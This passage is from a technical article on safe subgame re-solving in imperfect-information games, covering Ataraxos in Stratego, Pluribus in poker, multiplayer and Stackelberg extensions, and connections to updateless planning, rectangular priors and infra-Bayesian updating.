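Sokota and colleagues prove that a small enough step never makes play worse when all players share the same payoff. For two-player zero-sum games, they have only experimental evidence. They tested the method on versions of Hex and tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves, starting from a blueprint that moves at random. They estimated the program's exploitability, on a scale from 0 to 100, by training an opponent to beat it. One step at each decision reduced exploitability from 74 to 50 in Hex and from 78 to 50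 in tic-tac-toe. But a random blueprint is easy to improve, and they tested a stronger one only in direct matches. Kubicek and colleagues cite a more recent proof that learning algorithms of this general kind converge to equilibrium, but that doesn't imply that each step reduces exploitability.

### Ataraxos

The Stratego program, Ataraxos, learned by playing 163 million games against itself. A second network learned to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements of those pieces, plays 1,000 continuations up to 40 moves deep (counting both sides' moves), and performs one step of magnetic mirror descent. The whole process takes about 1.3 seconds.

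In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt, so he could try the same idea repeatedly. This made the match more likely to expose weaknesses than one of the same length against an opponent who didn't know, but it still didn't measure exploitability.

Sokota and colleagues also used Elo ratings to measure how much each part of the search contributes. The ratings of the versions with search are uncertain by roughly 30 to 50 points.

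| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No search | 2095 |
| Search used in the match | 2218 |
| Penalty for leaving the trained strategy 2.5 times as strong | 2160 |
| No penalty for leaving the trained strategy | 1733 |
| No penalty for leaving the reference strategy | 2174 |
| Hidden pieces guessed as if the opponent moved at random | 2148 |

Without the penalty for leaving its trained strategy, the program plays far worse than it does with no search at all. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search exploits quirks of the program's own network that other opponents don't share. Unsafe re-solving makes the same mistake in Coin Toss. In this full-sized game, the mistake lowered the program's rating by 362 points. They also acknowledge that a single step can improve a strategy only by a limited amount, and suggest that knowledge-limited solving might make better use of extra computing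 time.

### A gadget game that the program never builds

Kubicek and colleagues take many learning steps during play. They continue training the program's neural network from the current situation, using the same kind of algorithm that produced the blueprint. To add the resolving gadget, they create a small temporary network that decides whether the opponent stops or continues. Each round of training then has four stages:

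- A network trained to generate positions samples a starting position, weighted by how often chance and the program's own play lead there. Its training corrects for the opponent's past choices, which the gadget must leave out.
- The program plays the game out from this position with its current strategy.
- The temporary network compares the estimated value of continuing with the blueprint's estimated value for stopping, and adjusts the opponent's choice.
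- The program's network learns from the game, with the update multiplied by the probability that the opponent continues.

The program therefore never needs a list of the opponent's information sets. This works for the resolving gadget because the opponent has only two options at each set. In the max-margin gadget, the opponent chooses among all the starting sets, so the network would need an output for each one. In a large game, nobody knows in advance how many there are.

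The original safety theorem still applies if training reaches an equilibrium of the gadget game and the values for stopping are the correct best-response values, but in practice training ends early and the values are estimates. When the program re-solves again later in the game, it must also start from the network weights of its previous solution and keep training the network that samples positions. Otherwise, that network would describe a strategy the program no longer uses.

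### What a penalty guarantees

With their penalty for leaving the blueprint, Kubicek and colleagues re-solve using assumed ranges and no gadget. Unlike update equivalence, this lets the program train until it has fully solved the penalised game. Besides the bound on exploitability, they prove a bound on how far the strategies can move. Let σ_b and τ_b be the program's and the opponent's blueprint strategies, σ_η and τ_η the solution with penalty weight η, and D a measure of distance such as KL. Then

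$$D(\sigma_\eta,\sigma_b)+D(\tau_\eta,\tau_b)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\eta},$$

where ε is the total that the two players could gain by playing best responses to each other's blueprints.

A short argument shows why. At the solution, neither player would do better by returning to its blueprint, where the penalty is zero. Each player's penalty is therefore no larger than what it gains by having moved. With u as the program's payoff, adding the two gains gives

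$$\eta\left[D(\sigma_\eta,\sigma_b)+D(\tau_\eta,\tau_b)\right]\le u(\sigma_\eta,\tau_b)-u(\sigma_b,\tau_\eta)\le\varepsilon.$$

The last step holds because best responses do at least as well against the blueprints as σ_η and τ_η do. The bound on exploitability follows from this one. The bound on distance applies to both common-knowledge and knowledge-limited subgames, whereas gadget games need extra constraints to be safe in knowledge-limited ones.

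When the program re-solves only a subgame, ε measures what the players could gain inside that subgame with their ranges fixed. Suppose the blueprint for rock-paper-scissors has the opponent always play rock and the program always play paper. If the program assumes the opponent has played rock, it can't improve on paper, so ε and the bound on exploitability are both 0. But in the full game, the opponent can switch to scissors and win every time.

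Re-solving can also make a good strategy worse. Suppose the program's blueprint plays each move a third of the time, while the opponent's blueprint plays rock 34% of the time and paper and scissors 33% each. Re-solving with η = 0.2 shifts the program to about 35% paper, 33% rock and 32% scissors. This is slightly better within the subgame, but it raises the program's exploitability in the full game from 0 to about 0.017. The penalty limits the change, so a weaker one would allow a larger shift.

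A good blueprint for the whole game also doesn't guarantee a small ε in every subgame. If the blueprints lead to a subgame with probability P, the ε there can be as large as the ε for the whole game divided by P. A blueprint that is excellent overall may therefore play very badly in a subgame it reaches one time in a thousand. So the theorems don't show that a strong blueprint will change little, as Kubicek and colleagues expect. The proofs also treat strategies as distributions over complete plans, or in an equivalent form, while the networks output probabilities separately at each information set.

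### Results in small games and Battleship

Kubicek and colleagues measured exploitability exactly in five-card Goofspiel, Leduc hold'em and a tiny version of Battleship on a 2 × 2 board. For each game they took blueprints from early, middle and late in training, re-solved at every decision for up to ten seconds, and combined the results into one strategy. Every method improved the highly exploitable blueprints, and the implicit resolving gadget improved them most. But with the strongest blueprints in Goofspiel and Leduc, the gadget made the program slightly more exploitable, even though it has a safety proof for exact solutions. Kubicek and colleagues suggest that training stopped too soon and that the sampled positions and estimated values were noisy.

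The experiments also included full-sized Battleship, on 7 × 7 and 10 × 10 boards, and ten-card Goofspiel. The program re-solved for 10 or 30 seconds per decision. Its opponent was a blueprint from a separate training run that was given the same extra time for ordinary training. In Battleship, re-solving won more than 80% of games. Every method that trained for many steps beat the single-step method, which gained very little in Battleship. Re-solving with assumed ranges often did better than the gadget. More time helped the common-knowledge methods but seemed to hurt the knowledge-limited one.

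The opponents in these matches were fixed blueprints, plus a random player and a hand-written Battleship strategy in one further test. None was trained to exploit the re-solved strategy, so the matches could not have revealed the main danger of assuming ranges. The comparison with the single-step method also doesn't apply directly to Stratego, where Ataraxos gained 123 Elo points from one carefully tuned step.

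## Do the guarantees hold with more players or partly shared interests?

The proof of Theorem 1 shows that re-solving doesn't raise the most an opponent can earn. It needs the zero-sum assumption only at the end, to conclude that a lower value for the opponent means a higher one for the program. With a third player, the value the opponent loses may go to that player instead. If the program and the opponent share some interests, both may lose value.

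Li and Huang give a small three-player example. The program chooses between its old action and a new one, while an opponent secretly chooses to stay or leave. The third player, a bystander, makes no choice but still wins or loses. In the blueprint, the program plays its old action and the opponent stays.

| Program | Opponent | Program's payoff | Opponent's payoff | Bystander's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
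| Old action | Stays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old action | Leaves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New action | Stays | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| New action | Leaves | −1 | 0 | 1 |

If the opponent stays, both actions earn the program 0, so a re-solver may pick the new one. The opponent can get at most 0 with either action, so the new action keeps the opponent's payoff within its limit. With the new action, however, the opponent gets 0 only by leaving, and the program then loses 1 to the bystander. In a two-player zero-sum game, the program could not have lost anything to an opponent limited to 0.

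A limit on the bystander would have ruled out the new action, because the bystander's value rises from 0 to 1. However, Li and Huang calculate each player's value assuming that the other opponents keep to the blueprint, so such limits don't protect the program if two opponents change their play together.

In two-player zero-sum games, the players can also take their strategies from different equilibria and the pair will still be an equilibrium, so the program doesn't need to know which one the opponent has in mind. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), show how this fails with more players. In the Lemonade Stand Game, each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. The players are evenly spaced in every equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to space them evenly. Suppose the ring is a clock face and there are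 three players. One picks 12, expecting the others at 4 and 8. Another picks 5, expecting 1 and 9, and the last picks 10, expecting 2 and 6. Each has followed an equilibrium, but the players at 10 and 12 are only two hours apart, so the combination is not an equilibrium.

Equilibria are also harder to find. Ganzfried (2025) points out in *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* that CFR isn't guaranteed to converge to one with more than two players. Ganzfried tested an exact method on three-player Kuhn poker, which is tiny compared with hold'em.

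### Pluribus

Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's program for six-player no-limit hold'em, searched during play without any safety guarantee. They aimed to build a program that consistently beat strong human players, not one that reached an equilibrium or met any other theoretical standard.

Pluribus's blueprint came from self-play with a form of CFR and took 12,400 core hours, which would have cost about $144 on rented computers. Pluribus followed the blueprint in the first betting round, unless an opponent's bet was far from any size in the blueprint. In later rounds it searched, taking between 1 and 33 seconds for each subgame.

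Each search began from the players' ranges, which Pluribus calculated from the strategies it had already computed for them. Unsafe re-solving begins the same way. Pluribus then worked out a strategy for every hand it could hold, so that its bets wouldn't give away the actual one. If a search stopped before the end of the game, each player still in the hand chose among four ways to continue: the blueprint, or a version of it that folded more, called more or raised more. In the two-player method from 2018, only the opponent had this choice. The choice protects against opponents who change their play later in the hand, but not against those who have already played differently from what Pluribus assumed.

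Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats, and adjusted both results for luck.

| Format | Hands | Pluribus's win rate (mbb/h) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of Pluribus, five professionals | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Five copies of Pluribus, one professional | 10,000 | 32 | 15 |

In the first format, thirteen professionals took turns over 12 days. They played under fixed aliases, so they could study the habits of Pluribus and of each other. Pluribus's results stayed fairly steady, which suggests that nobody found a serious weakness. But its win rate is less than two standard errors above zero, and is statistically significant only in the one-sided test that Brown and Sandholm used. In the second format, two professionals played 5,000 hands each.

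These matches are good evidence that unsafe search can work well with six players. They don't show how much Pluribus would lose to an opponent who knew its algorithm, or to several opponents working together.

### Checking a strategy after re-solving it

In November 2026, Li and Huang proved what they describe as the first safety theorem for re-solving with three or more independent players. It concerns the *best-response gap*, the most that any one player could gain by changing strategy while everyone else's stays fixed. If the program re-solves a subgame and replaces σ with σ′, then

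$$\text{Gap}(\sigma')\le\text{Gap}(\sigma)+A+\sum_q M_q+\Theta+\varepsilon.$$

A is the most the program could gain by changing its play in the subgame while the opponents follow the blueprint, and ε is the part of that gain the new strategy misses. M_q measures how far opponent q's best-response values rise above its blueprint values. Θ is an upper bound on how much the players' total payoff can change. It is zero in poker, unless the house takes a share of the pot.

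The theorem doesn't guarantee that this sum will be small, so the program calculates it after re-solving and goes back to the blueprint if it exceeds a chosen tolerance.

The resolving gadget makes this check unnecessary with two players, but not with more. Its starting probabilities include the play of chance and the program, but an opponent's counterfactual value also depends on how the other opponents play, so no single set of starting probabilities is right for every opponent. In one three-player game, the gadget gave margins of −0.46 and −0.74 for a strategy that hadn't changed.

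Li and Huang counted an update as harmful if it raised the gap by more than 0.02 antes. With the resolving gadget, 29% of updates were harmful in three-player Kuhn poker and 2% in three-player Leduc. When they weighted the starting positions by every player's earlier play, as Pluribus did, 20% were harmful in Kuhn and 2% in Leduc. The check rejected every harmful update, and accepted 41% of the resolving gadget's updates in Kuhn and 86% in Leduc. With a tolerance of zero, it would have accepted none in Kuhn and 47% in Leduc.

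The gap can grow even when the program hasn't become easier to beat. In another of Li and Huang's examples, a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent can win 1 immediately or enter a subgame. In the blueprint, the opponent enters and the program accepts 0, although it could win 1. If re-solving makes the program win 1 there, the most the opponent can win is still 1, so the change is safe in the ordinary sense. Yet the gap doubles from 1 to 2, because an opponent who enters now loses 1 when it could have won 1. Some of the updates in the poker tests may have counted as harmful for the same reason.

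Li and Huang suggest adding the check to programs like Pluribus. But the theorem covers only subgames that run to the end of the game, and some of Pluribus's searches stopped earlier. Li and Huang call extending the theorem to such depth-limited searches the main open problem.

### When the program commits and a follower responds

In a *Stackelberg* game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower plays a best response to it. Researchers have used this model to plan airport patrols and protect wildlife from poachers. The players' interests may partly coincide, so hurting the follower doesn't necessarily help the leader. *Safe Search for Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Ling and Brown, 2021) adapts safe re-solving to this setting, with the program as leader.

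In their example, chance picks branch A or branch B with equal probability. The follower sees which branch was picked, then exits or stays. If the follower stays, play enters a subgame that the program can re-solve. The table gives the program's payoff first and the follower's second.

| Branch | Follower exits | Follower stays, blueprint | Follower stays, unconstrained re-solve |
|---|---|---|---|
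| A | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, −1 |
| B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

Under the blueprint, the follower stays in A and exits in B, so each player averages (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. Re-solving raises the program's payoff in both subgames, but the follower knows that the program will re-solve and changes its choices. The follower would now lose 1 by staying in A, so it exits. In B it stays, because staying gives it 4 and exiting gives it 2. The program's average falls to (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.

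To keep the follower's choices the same, the program must give the follower at least 0 in A and at most 2 in B. In two-player zero-sum games, the limits only stopped the opponent from getting too much, but here the program must also give the follower enough. *Function Approximation for Solving Stackelberg Equilibrium in Large Perfect Information Games* (2022) uses the term *minimum required incentive* for the least that the leader must promise for a branch to be reached. Suppose the program finds a strategy in A worth 1.8 to itself and 0.2 to the follower. The follower still stays, and the program averages (1.8 + 2)/2 = 1.9.

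The bounds also have to work for all subgames together. In another example, the follower can exit for 0 before chance picks one of two identical subgames. Under the blueprint, each subgame is worth 1 to both players. An unconstrained re-solve makes a subgame worth 2 to the program and −1 to the follower. If the program re-solved only one subgame, staying would be worth (−1 + 1)/2 = 0 to the follower. The follower would still stay if it broke ties in the program's favour. But the program re-solves whichever subgame it reaches, so staying is worth −1. The follower therefore exits, and the program gets 0 instead of 1. This is the same mistake as using a gift twice. The program can avoid it by leaving the follower at least 0 in each subgame.

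To find bounds in larger games, Ling and Brown first compute the follower's best response to the blueprint. At each follower decision, they normally set a dividing line halfway between the values of the best and second-best actions. The best action's value must stay above the line, and the others must stay below it. A gadget game can enforce these bounds. To enforce a minimum, it lets the follower stop and take that amount, which gives the program a payoff of minus infinity, so the program has to make continuing at least as attractive.

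Ling and Brown guarantee that the program earns at least as much as it would with the blueprint, if the follower plays a best response in both cases. This is narrower than safety in a zero-sum game, which holds whatever the opponent does. The guarantee also relies on the follower breaking ties in the program's favour. Because the bounds keep the follower on its old path, the program can't find a better plan that would lead the follower elsewhere.

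The method saved a lot of time in five-card Goofspiel. The blueprint earned the program 5.03 points, and re-solving for up to 100 seconds per subgame raised this to 5.29. A solver working on the whole game had made no improvement after 10,000 seconds, though it reached 5.65 after 18,000. Ling and Brown also tried loosening the bounds to allow eight times as much slack. This raised the Goofspiel result to 5.56, but in a version of Leduc where the house takes a share, it left the program worse off than with its blueprint.

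### When a mediator recommends moves

In a *correlated equilibrium*, a mediator privately recommends moves to the players, and no player can expect to gain by disobeying. Traffic lights similarly signal one driver to go and another to stop. In *Safe Subgame Resolving for Extensive Form Correlated Equilibrium*, Ling and Fang (2022) study a version in which the recommendations arrive one decision at a time. A full plan has to cover combinations of both players' moves, which takes more than 100 million numbers even for Battleship on a 3 × 2 grid. Ling and Fang's mediator therefore starts with a simple blueprint and re-solves only the subgame that the players reach.

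Here the new recommendations must not give players more reason to disobey. Suppose obeying a recommendation is worth 5 to a player under the blueprint and disobeying is worth 3. The mediator can shrink this difference of 2 to zero without making disobedience profitable. Ling and Fang split the difference evenly, so obeying must stay worth at least 4 and disobeying at most 4. If disobeying was already the better choice, the mediator may not lower the value of obeying or raise the value of disobeying. When several subgames could follow, the mediator also divides the difference among them, because a player deciding whether to obey doesn't yet know which subgame will come.

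Ling and Fang call re-solving *safe* if, for every recommendation, the gain from disobeying is either no larger than under the blueprint or no larger than zero. It is *fully safe* if the players' total payoff is also no lower than under the blueprint, though one player could still end up worse off. Their proof covers two-player games without chance events.

They tested the method on a small game of Battleship with six squares, one-square ships and three shots. A player who sank the other's ship gained 1 point, and the other player lost 2. The blueprint placed ships and fired at random. Re-solving all 36 subgames raised the players' total payoff by about 0.167. Each sinking lowered that total by 1 point, so a ship was sunk in about 28% of games instead of 44%.

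### Teams against an adversary

Some games with many players are still zero-sum between two sides. In an *adversarial team game*, teammates share the same payoff and can agree on a strategy beforehand, including secret random choices, but they can't communicate during play. Colluding poker players are one example. *A Marriage between Adversarial Team Games and 2-player Games* (2022) proves that, under mild assumptions, such a game can be converted into a two-player zero-sum game. In the converted game, each team has a single coordinator who plays for it, and lowering one side's value again raises the other's.

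The coordinator has to choose each teammate's action without using the other teammates' private cards, so it is like a player who forgets. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) therefore treats team games as games of imperfect recall, but most re-solving methods assume perfect recall.

*Subgame Solving in Adversarial Team Games* (Zhang, Carminati and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by having the coordinator give instructions for every hand a teammate might hold. The team can use these instructions and the public information to track which positions are possible. The same position can arise under different instructions, so the ordinary max-margin gadget doesn't apply directly. The paper's *team-maxmargin* method instead calculates a margin for each set of positions that the opposing team might consider possible, and maximises the smallest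 margin.

A team can provably re-solve in this way throughout the game without becoming more exploitable than its blueprint. This is the same guarantee as in the two-player case, with each team treated as one player. It therefore holds even if the adversaries coordinate perfectly, but only if the program plans for every member of its own team. The solver also keeps the current strategy as an option while it searches for better ones, so stopping early doesn't make the team worse off.

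Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 16 small games, including team versions of Kuhn, Leduc and liar's dice, each with a single adversary. They measured how far the team's result against a best-responding adversary fell short of the equilibrium value. With the shortest time limit, re-solving closed 39% of this gap on average. With five times as long, it closed about 65%, though results for individual games ranged from 8.5% to 95%. The blueprints had a lot of room for improvement because the researchers had deliberately stopped computing them early. Re-solving would probably have improved stronger blueprints less.

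## Does safe re-solving achieve what an updateless plan would?

Safe re-solving achieves part of what an updateless plan would. It stops a program that has observed something from undoing the protection its blueprint gave it, but it doesn't generally find the plan that would have been best before the observation.

An updateless program would solve the *ex ante* problem, choosing a whole strategy σ to do as well as possible against the worst opponent strategy τ:

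$$\max_{\sigma}\;\min_{\tau}\;u(\sigma,\tau).$$

An updateful program, which chooses after observing, needs an assumption about how the opponent has played so far. It can use a single belief, as unsafe re-solving does, or prepare for the worst opponent strategy that could have led to the observation.

### One fixed belief

If the program has one fixed belief about the opponent, replanning agrees with the original plan. Suppose it is certain that the opponent plays τ, and it observes o before its first decision. Its expected payoff is then an average over the possible observations:

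$$u(\sigma,\tau)=\sum_o P(o)\;\mathbb{E}[u\mid o,\sigma,\tau].$$

The program's strategy doesn't affect P(o), and what it plans to do after o affects only one term of the sum. The best plan must therefore maximise every term with positive probability, and an updateful program maximises the same term when it observes o. With perfect recall, the argument extends to later decisions. Aryal and Stauber (2014), in *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players*, describe this agreement between the plan and the updateful choice as the main implication of Kuhn's theorem. The agreement covers every information set the player expects to reach with positive probability.

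Without perfect recall, a plan can look correct at each step even though a different plan would be better. Suppose a player moves left or right twice and has forgotten the first move by the second. The payoff is 1 for two lefts, 2 for two rights and 0 for anything else. If the plan is to go left both times, changing either move alone would lower the payoff, but going right twice would raise it. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore treat this step-by-step stability as a weaker requirement than ex ante optimality for players who forget.

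### A plan for many possible opponents

The agreement can fail even with perfect recall if the plan has to work against many possible opponents. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, study an agent that minimises its worst-case expected loss over a set of probability distributions it considers possible. In their simplest example, the agent predicts a hidden number that is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise. A wrong prediction has a loss of 1. Before predicting, the agent sees a signal, also 0 or 1, but does not know how the signal relates to the number.

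Before the signal appears, the agent's best plan is to predict 1 whatever it sees. This loses 1/3 on average, however the signal and the number are related. After either signal, the number could be 1 with any probability from 0 to 1, so the lowest expected loss the agent can guarantee is 1/2, by predicting 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent therefore knows in advance that it will abandon its plan and that its average loss will rise from 1/3 to 1/2.

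When the agent replans, it guards against two worst cases that can't both be true. The number might always be 0 after one of the signals, but it can't always be 0 after both, because then it could never be 1. The agent took this into account when it made the original plan.

Grünwald and Halpern explain the reversal by imagining a bookie who picks the distribution. If the bookie picks before the signal, the original plan stays right after the signal. If the bookie picks after the signal, the agent should have planned from the start to randomise. In the second game, the signal can leave the agent worse off, because the bookie sees it too.

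A poker opponent is more like the first bookie. Its strategy has to cover every deal, and bringing a hand into the subgame means giving up what that hand could have earned elsewhere. In Coin Toss, a program that ignored this and prepared for the worst possible range after Play would guess heads half the time instead of the optimal quarter.

Aryal and Stauber construct a game in which the same kind of reversal is almost complete. The opponent chooses L, R or O. If it chooses O, the game ends and the program loses 1. Otherwise the program chooses M or N without knowing whether the opponent chose L or R.

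| Opponent's choice | Program plays M | Program plays N |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | 101 |
| R | 101 | 100 |

Suppose the program is given that the opponent chooses R at least 95% of the time, but has no information about the other 5%. Before play, whatever the program plans, the worst case is that the opponent puts the whole 5% on O. The program's choice then matters only against R, so it plans to play M. Once it observes that the opponent did not choose O, the worst case is that the opponent put the 5% on L, where M earns nothing, so the program now plays N about 99% of the time.

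### Rectangular sets

Replanning for the worst case is harmless if the worst cases after different observations can all be true together. A set of distributions with this property is *rectangular*. More exactly, take the probabilities of the observations from one distribution in the set, and take the conditional probabilities after each observation from any others. If the result is always in the set, the set is rectangular. For any payoff f and observation x, it follows that

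$$\min_{P}\sum_x P(x)\,\mathbb{E}_P[f\mid x]\;=\;\min_{P}\sum_x P(x)\,\min_{Q}\,\mathbb{E}_Q[f\mid x],$$

where P and Q both range over the set. The left side is the ex ante evaluation, and the right side finds the worst case separately after each observation.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that if the set of distributions is rectangular, every rule that is minimax optimal after the observation is also minimax optimal before it. The converse also holds if every distribution in the set gives every observation a positive probability. In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) prove a related result about preferences. An agent that judges plans by their worst expected payoff ranks them consistently over time exactly when its set is rectangular and it updates each distribution by Bayes' rule. In an individual problem, the optimal rules before and after the observation may agree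 even if the set isn't rectangular.

Any set of distributions can be enlarged until it is rectangular, but the enlarged set may no longer reflect something the agent knew. In the prediction example, the smallest rectangular set containing the original includes every possible distribution. The agent's plan and its later choice now agree, but only because the agent no longer uses the fact that the number is 1 two thirds of the time. In Aryal and Stauber's game, enlarging the program's set makes the program plan from the start to play mostly N.

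Aryal and Stauber add a third player and show that this remedy can fail altogether. They require any two players to hold the same beliefs about the third, and each player to treat the others' strategies as independent. Under these requirements, a set that is rectangular for one player's information may not be rectangular for another's.

If a re-solving program enlarged the set, it would have to prepare for opponents that cannot exist. In Coin Toss, the enlarged set would include an opponent that always chooses Play and always has heads, even though the coin is fair. The program needs another way to stay consistent with its plan.

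### What the other branches had at stake

In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) keep the original set of priors and let the update depend on the plan. Their example is an urn with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent bets on black or red and wins 1 if that colour comes up. A yellow ball pays nothing in one version of the bet and 1 in the other, whichever colour the agent chose. The agent thinks the probability of red could be anything from 1/4 to 5/12.

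If yellow pays nothing, the agent prefers black, which wins with probability 1/3, while red could win with probability as low as 1/4. If yellow pays 1, the agent prefers red, because red and yellow together have a probability of exactly 2/3, while a bet on black could win with probability as low as 7/12.

Suppose the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. The two versions are identical from this point on. If the agent updates every distribution, the probability of black lies between 4/9 and 4/7, so a bet on black wins at least 4/9 of the time and a bet on red at least 3/7. The agent therefore bets on black in both versions, which contradicts its plan in the second.

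Hanany and Klibanoff's agent keeps only some of the updated distributions. It keeps those that give black a probability between 1/2 and 4/7 in the version where yellow would have paid nothing, and between 4/9 and 1/2 in the version where yellow would have paid 1. It then follows its plan in both versions. They show that, in general, a consistent update has to depend on the earlier choice, the options that were available, or both.

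*Consequentialism* is the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Galanis (2019) states in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs* that preferences sensitive to ambiguity (uncertainty without known probabilities) must violate either consequentialism or dynamic consistency. Safe re-solving can be read as giving up consequentialism, because the limits on the opponent's values come from outside the subgame and can lead a program to play two identical subgames differently.

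We can see what the limits need to summarise by writing out the opponent's best result. Fix the program's play everywhere except in one subgame, and let v_I be the opponent's best-response value at starting information set I. The most that the opponent can earn in the full game is

$$F(v)=\max_{\tau}\left[c(\tau)+\sum_I \pi_I\,\tau_I\,v_I\right].$$

Here τ is the opponent's play outside the subgame, τ_I is the probability that the opponent plays to reach I, and π_I is the probability that chance and the program lead there. c(τ) is what the opponent earns when play never enters the subgame. F contains everything at stake in the rest of the game.

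An ex ante optimal subgame strategy would minimise F. Unsafe re-solving fixes τ and minimises only the sum, while planning for the worst range minimises the largest v_I. Safe re-solving keeps each v_I at or below its blueprint value, so F can't rise.

The blueprint determines how much information the limits contain about the other branches. With an equilibrium blueprint in Coin Toss, the limits are 0.50 on heads and −0.50 on tails, which is what the opponent could get by selling. With the poor blueprint, they reflect only how well that blueprint played after the opponent chose Play, and the program has to recover the missing information from gifts.

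### Promised values

Economists study a similar problem in long-term contracts. Suppose an employer promises a worker a bonus next year to encourage effort this year. By next year, the effort is in the past, so an employer who planned afresh would drop the bonus. A worker who foresees this won't make the effort.

The standard solution in recursive contract theory is to carry forward a *promised value*. For example, the original contract might promise the worker a future worth 10 after a good year and 4 after a bad one. When the next year begins, the employer can choose any continuation that is worth the promised amount to the worker. The employer needs to remember only this amount, not the contract's whole history.

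In nested re-solving, the opponent's values serve much the same purpose as the value promised to a worker. DeepStack's new strategy could differ completely from the one it had discarded, as long as it respected those values. The main difference is that a promised value sets a minimum for the worker's payoff, while the limit in a zero-sum game sets a maximum for the opponent's. Ling and Brown's Stackelberg method needs both kinds of bound. This comparison is an interpretation, not an established equivalence.

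### The infra-Bayesian update

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making for agents that judge plans by their worst expected result over a set of possibilities. Each possibility consists of a measure, which is like a probability distribution but need not add up to 1, and a constant called the *offset*. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes how the agent updates after an observation. It restricts each measure to the branch it has observed, but does not discard the value of the other branches. It adds that value to the offset. For a measure m, an offset b and an observed branch L, this gives

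$$(m,\,b)\;\longmapsto\;\left(m|_L,\;\;b+\int_{\text{not }L} g\,dm\right),$$

where g is the payoff on the branches that did not occur. A further step rescales the result. If the set contains only one ordinary probability distribution, the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

The prediction example shows what the offset does. Score 1 for a correct prediction, and suppose the agent sees signal 0, having planned to predict 1 after signal 1. Let a be the probability that the signal is 0 and the number is 1, and let c be the probability that both are 0. The offset is then 2/3 − a, the probability that the agent would have seen signal 1 and been right. If the agent now predicts 1 with probability p, the total is

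$$p\,a+(1-p)\,c+\tfrac23-a.$$

The worst case is a = 2/3 and c = 0, which gives 2p/3. The agent should therefore set p to 1, as it planned. Without the offset, it would have chosen p = 1/2.

The answer depends on the plan for the branch that didn't occur. Suppose the agent had planned to predict 0 after signal 1. The offset would be 1/3 − c, and the agent would do best by predicting 0 now as well. That guarantees a score of only 1/3, whereas predicting 1 after both signals would have guaranteed 2/3. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* uses the payoff function under evaluation for g as well, so the agent can compare whole plans and find the better one instead of keeping a poor one.

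The offsets preserve more information than the limits do. Every possibility in the set has its own offset, so an agent that knew all the offsets could recover the function F and choose the ex ante best strategy. A safe re-solver keeps only one number, the limit, for each of the opponent's starting information sets. This makes the method practical in poker, but the program cannot determine whether exceeding a limit would do any harm. The parallel between offsets and limits is, again, an interpretation and not a theorem.

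### Consistency with the blueprint

The safety guarantee is relative to the program's blueprint, not to the best strategy it could have chosen. A poor blueprint can set limits that rule out the optimal continuation strategy, as the always-rock blueprint did in rock-paper-scissors. Re-solving also can't change the moves the program has already made, even if a better plan would have begun differently.

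Epstein and Schneider discuss the same limited kind of consistency in Hansen and Sargent's model of cautious economic planning. In that model, the agent updates its set of distributions based on one earlier plan. If another plan is at least as good as this one after every observation, it is also at least as good beforehand, but the ranking of two other plans may reverse. Epstein and Schneider point out that the agent can act differently in two situations with the same remaining options because of what would have happened on a branch that did not occur.

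The resolving gadget is consistent in a similar sense, because any strategy that does as well as the blueprint in the gadget is at least as good as the blueprint in the full game. But the gadget can rank other pairs of strategies in the wrong order. In Coin Toss, it ranks guessing heads 75% of the time above the optimal strategy.

### Ties in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, an updateful program may have no reason to abandon the ex ante optimal plan. Every such plan is a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the opponent. If the program believes the opponent is playing that strategy, each planned action will still be optimal when the time comes to take it.

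Grünwald and Halpern (2008) make the equivalent point for their bookie game in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*. The ex ante minimax rule is always a best response to a particular distribution, which depends on the losses. In the prediction example, the signal and the number are independent under this distribution, so an agent that updated it on the signal would still predict 1.

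A suitable belief therefore makes the plan acceptable, but it may make other strategies acceptable too, as in the tie between calling and folding the Queen in Kuhn's game.

The Monty Hall problem shows that preparing for the worst case can also leave a tie between plans. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. The contestant picks door 1, and the host, who never reveals the car, opens door 2 or door 3. The contestant doesn't know how the host chooses when the car is behind door 1. Before the host opens a door, the best plan is to always switch, which loses one time in three. Planning to choose between the two closed doors with equal probability would lose half the time.

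After the host has opened door 3, the probability that the car is behind door 1 could be anything from 0 to 1/2. Switching now loses half the time in the worst case, and so does choosing evenly. The contestant can still switch, but the updated criterion no longer recommends it over the even choice. (Grünwald and Halpern list only the even choice as the result of updating.)

### When the plan and the later choice really conflict

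If the game isn't zero-sum, the best plan can require an action that is strictly worse than an alternative at the time it is taken. In Scott Garrabrant's card game, for example, player A receives a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to player B. B then states a probability p that the card is high. A loses p² dollars whatever the card is. B loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high, so B does best by giving an honest estimate. B can't see A, but understands A well enough to predict A's policy.

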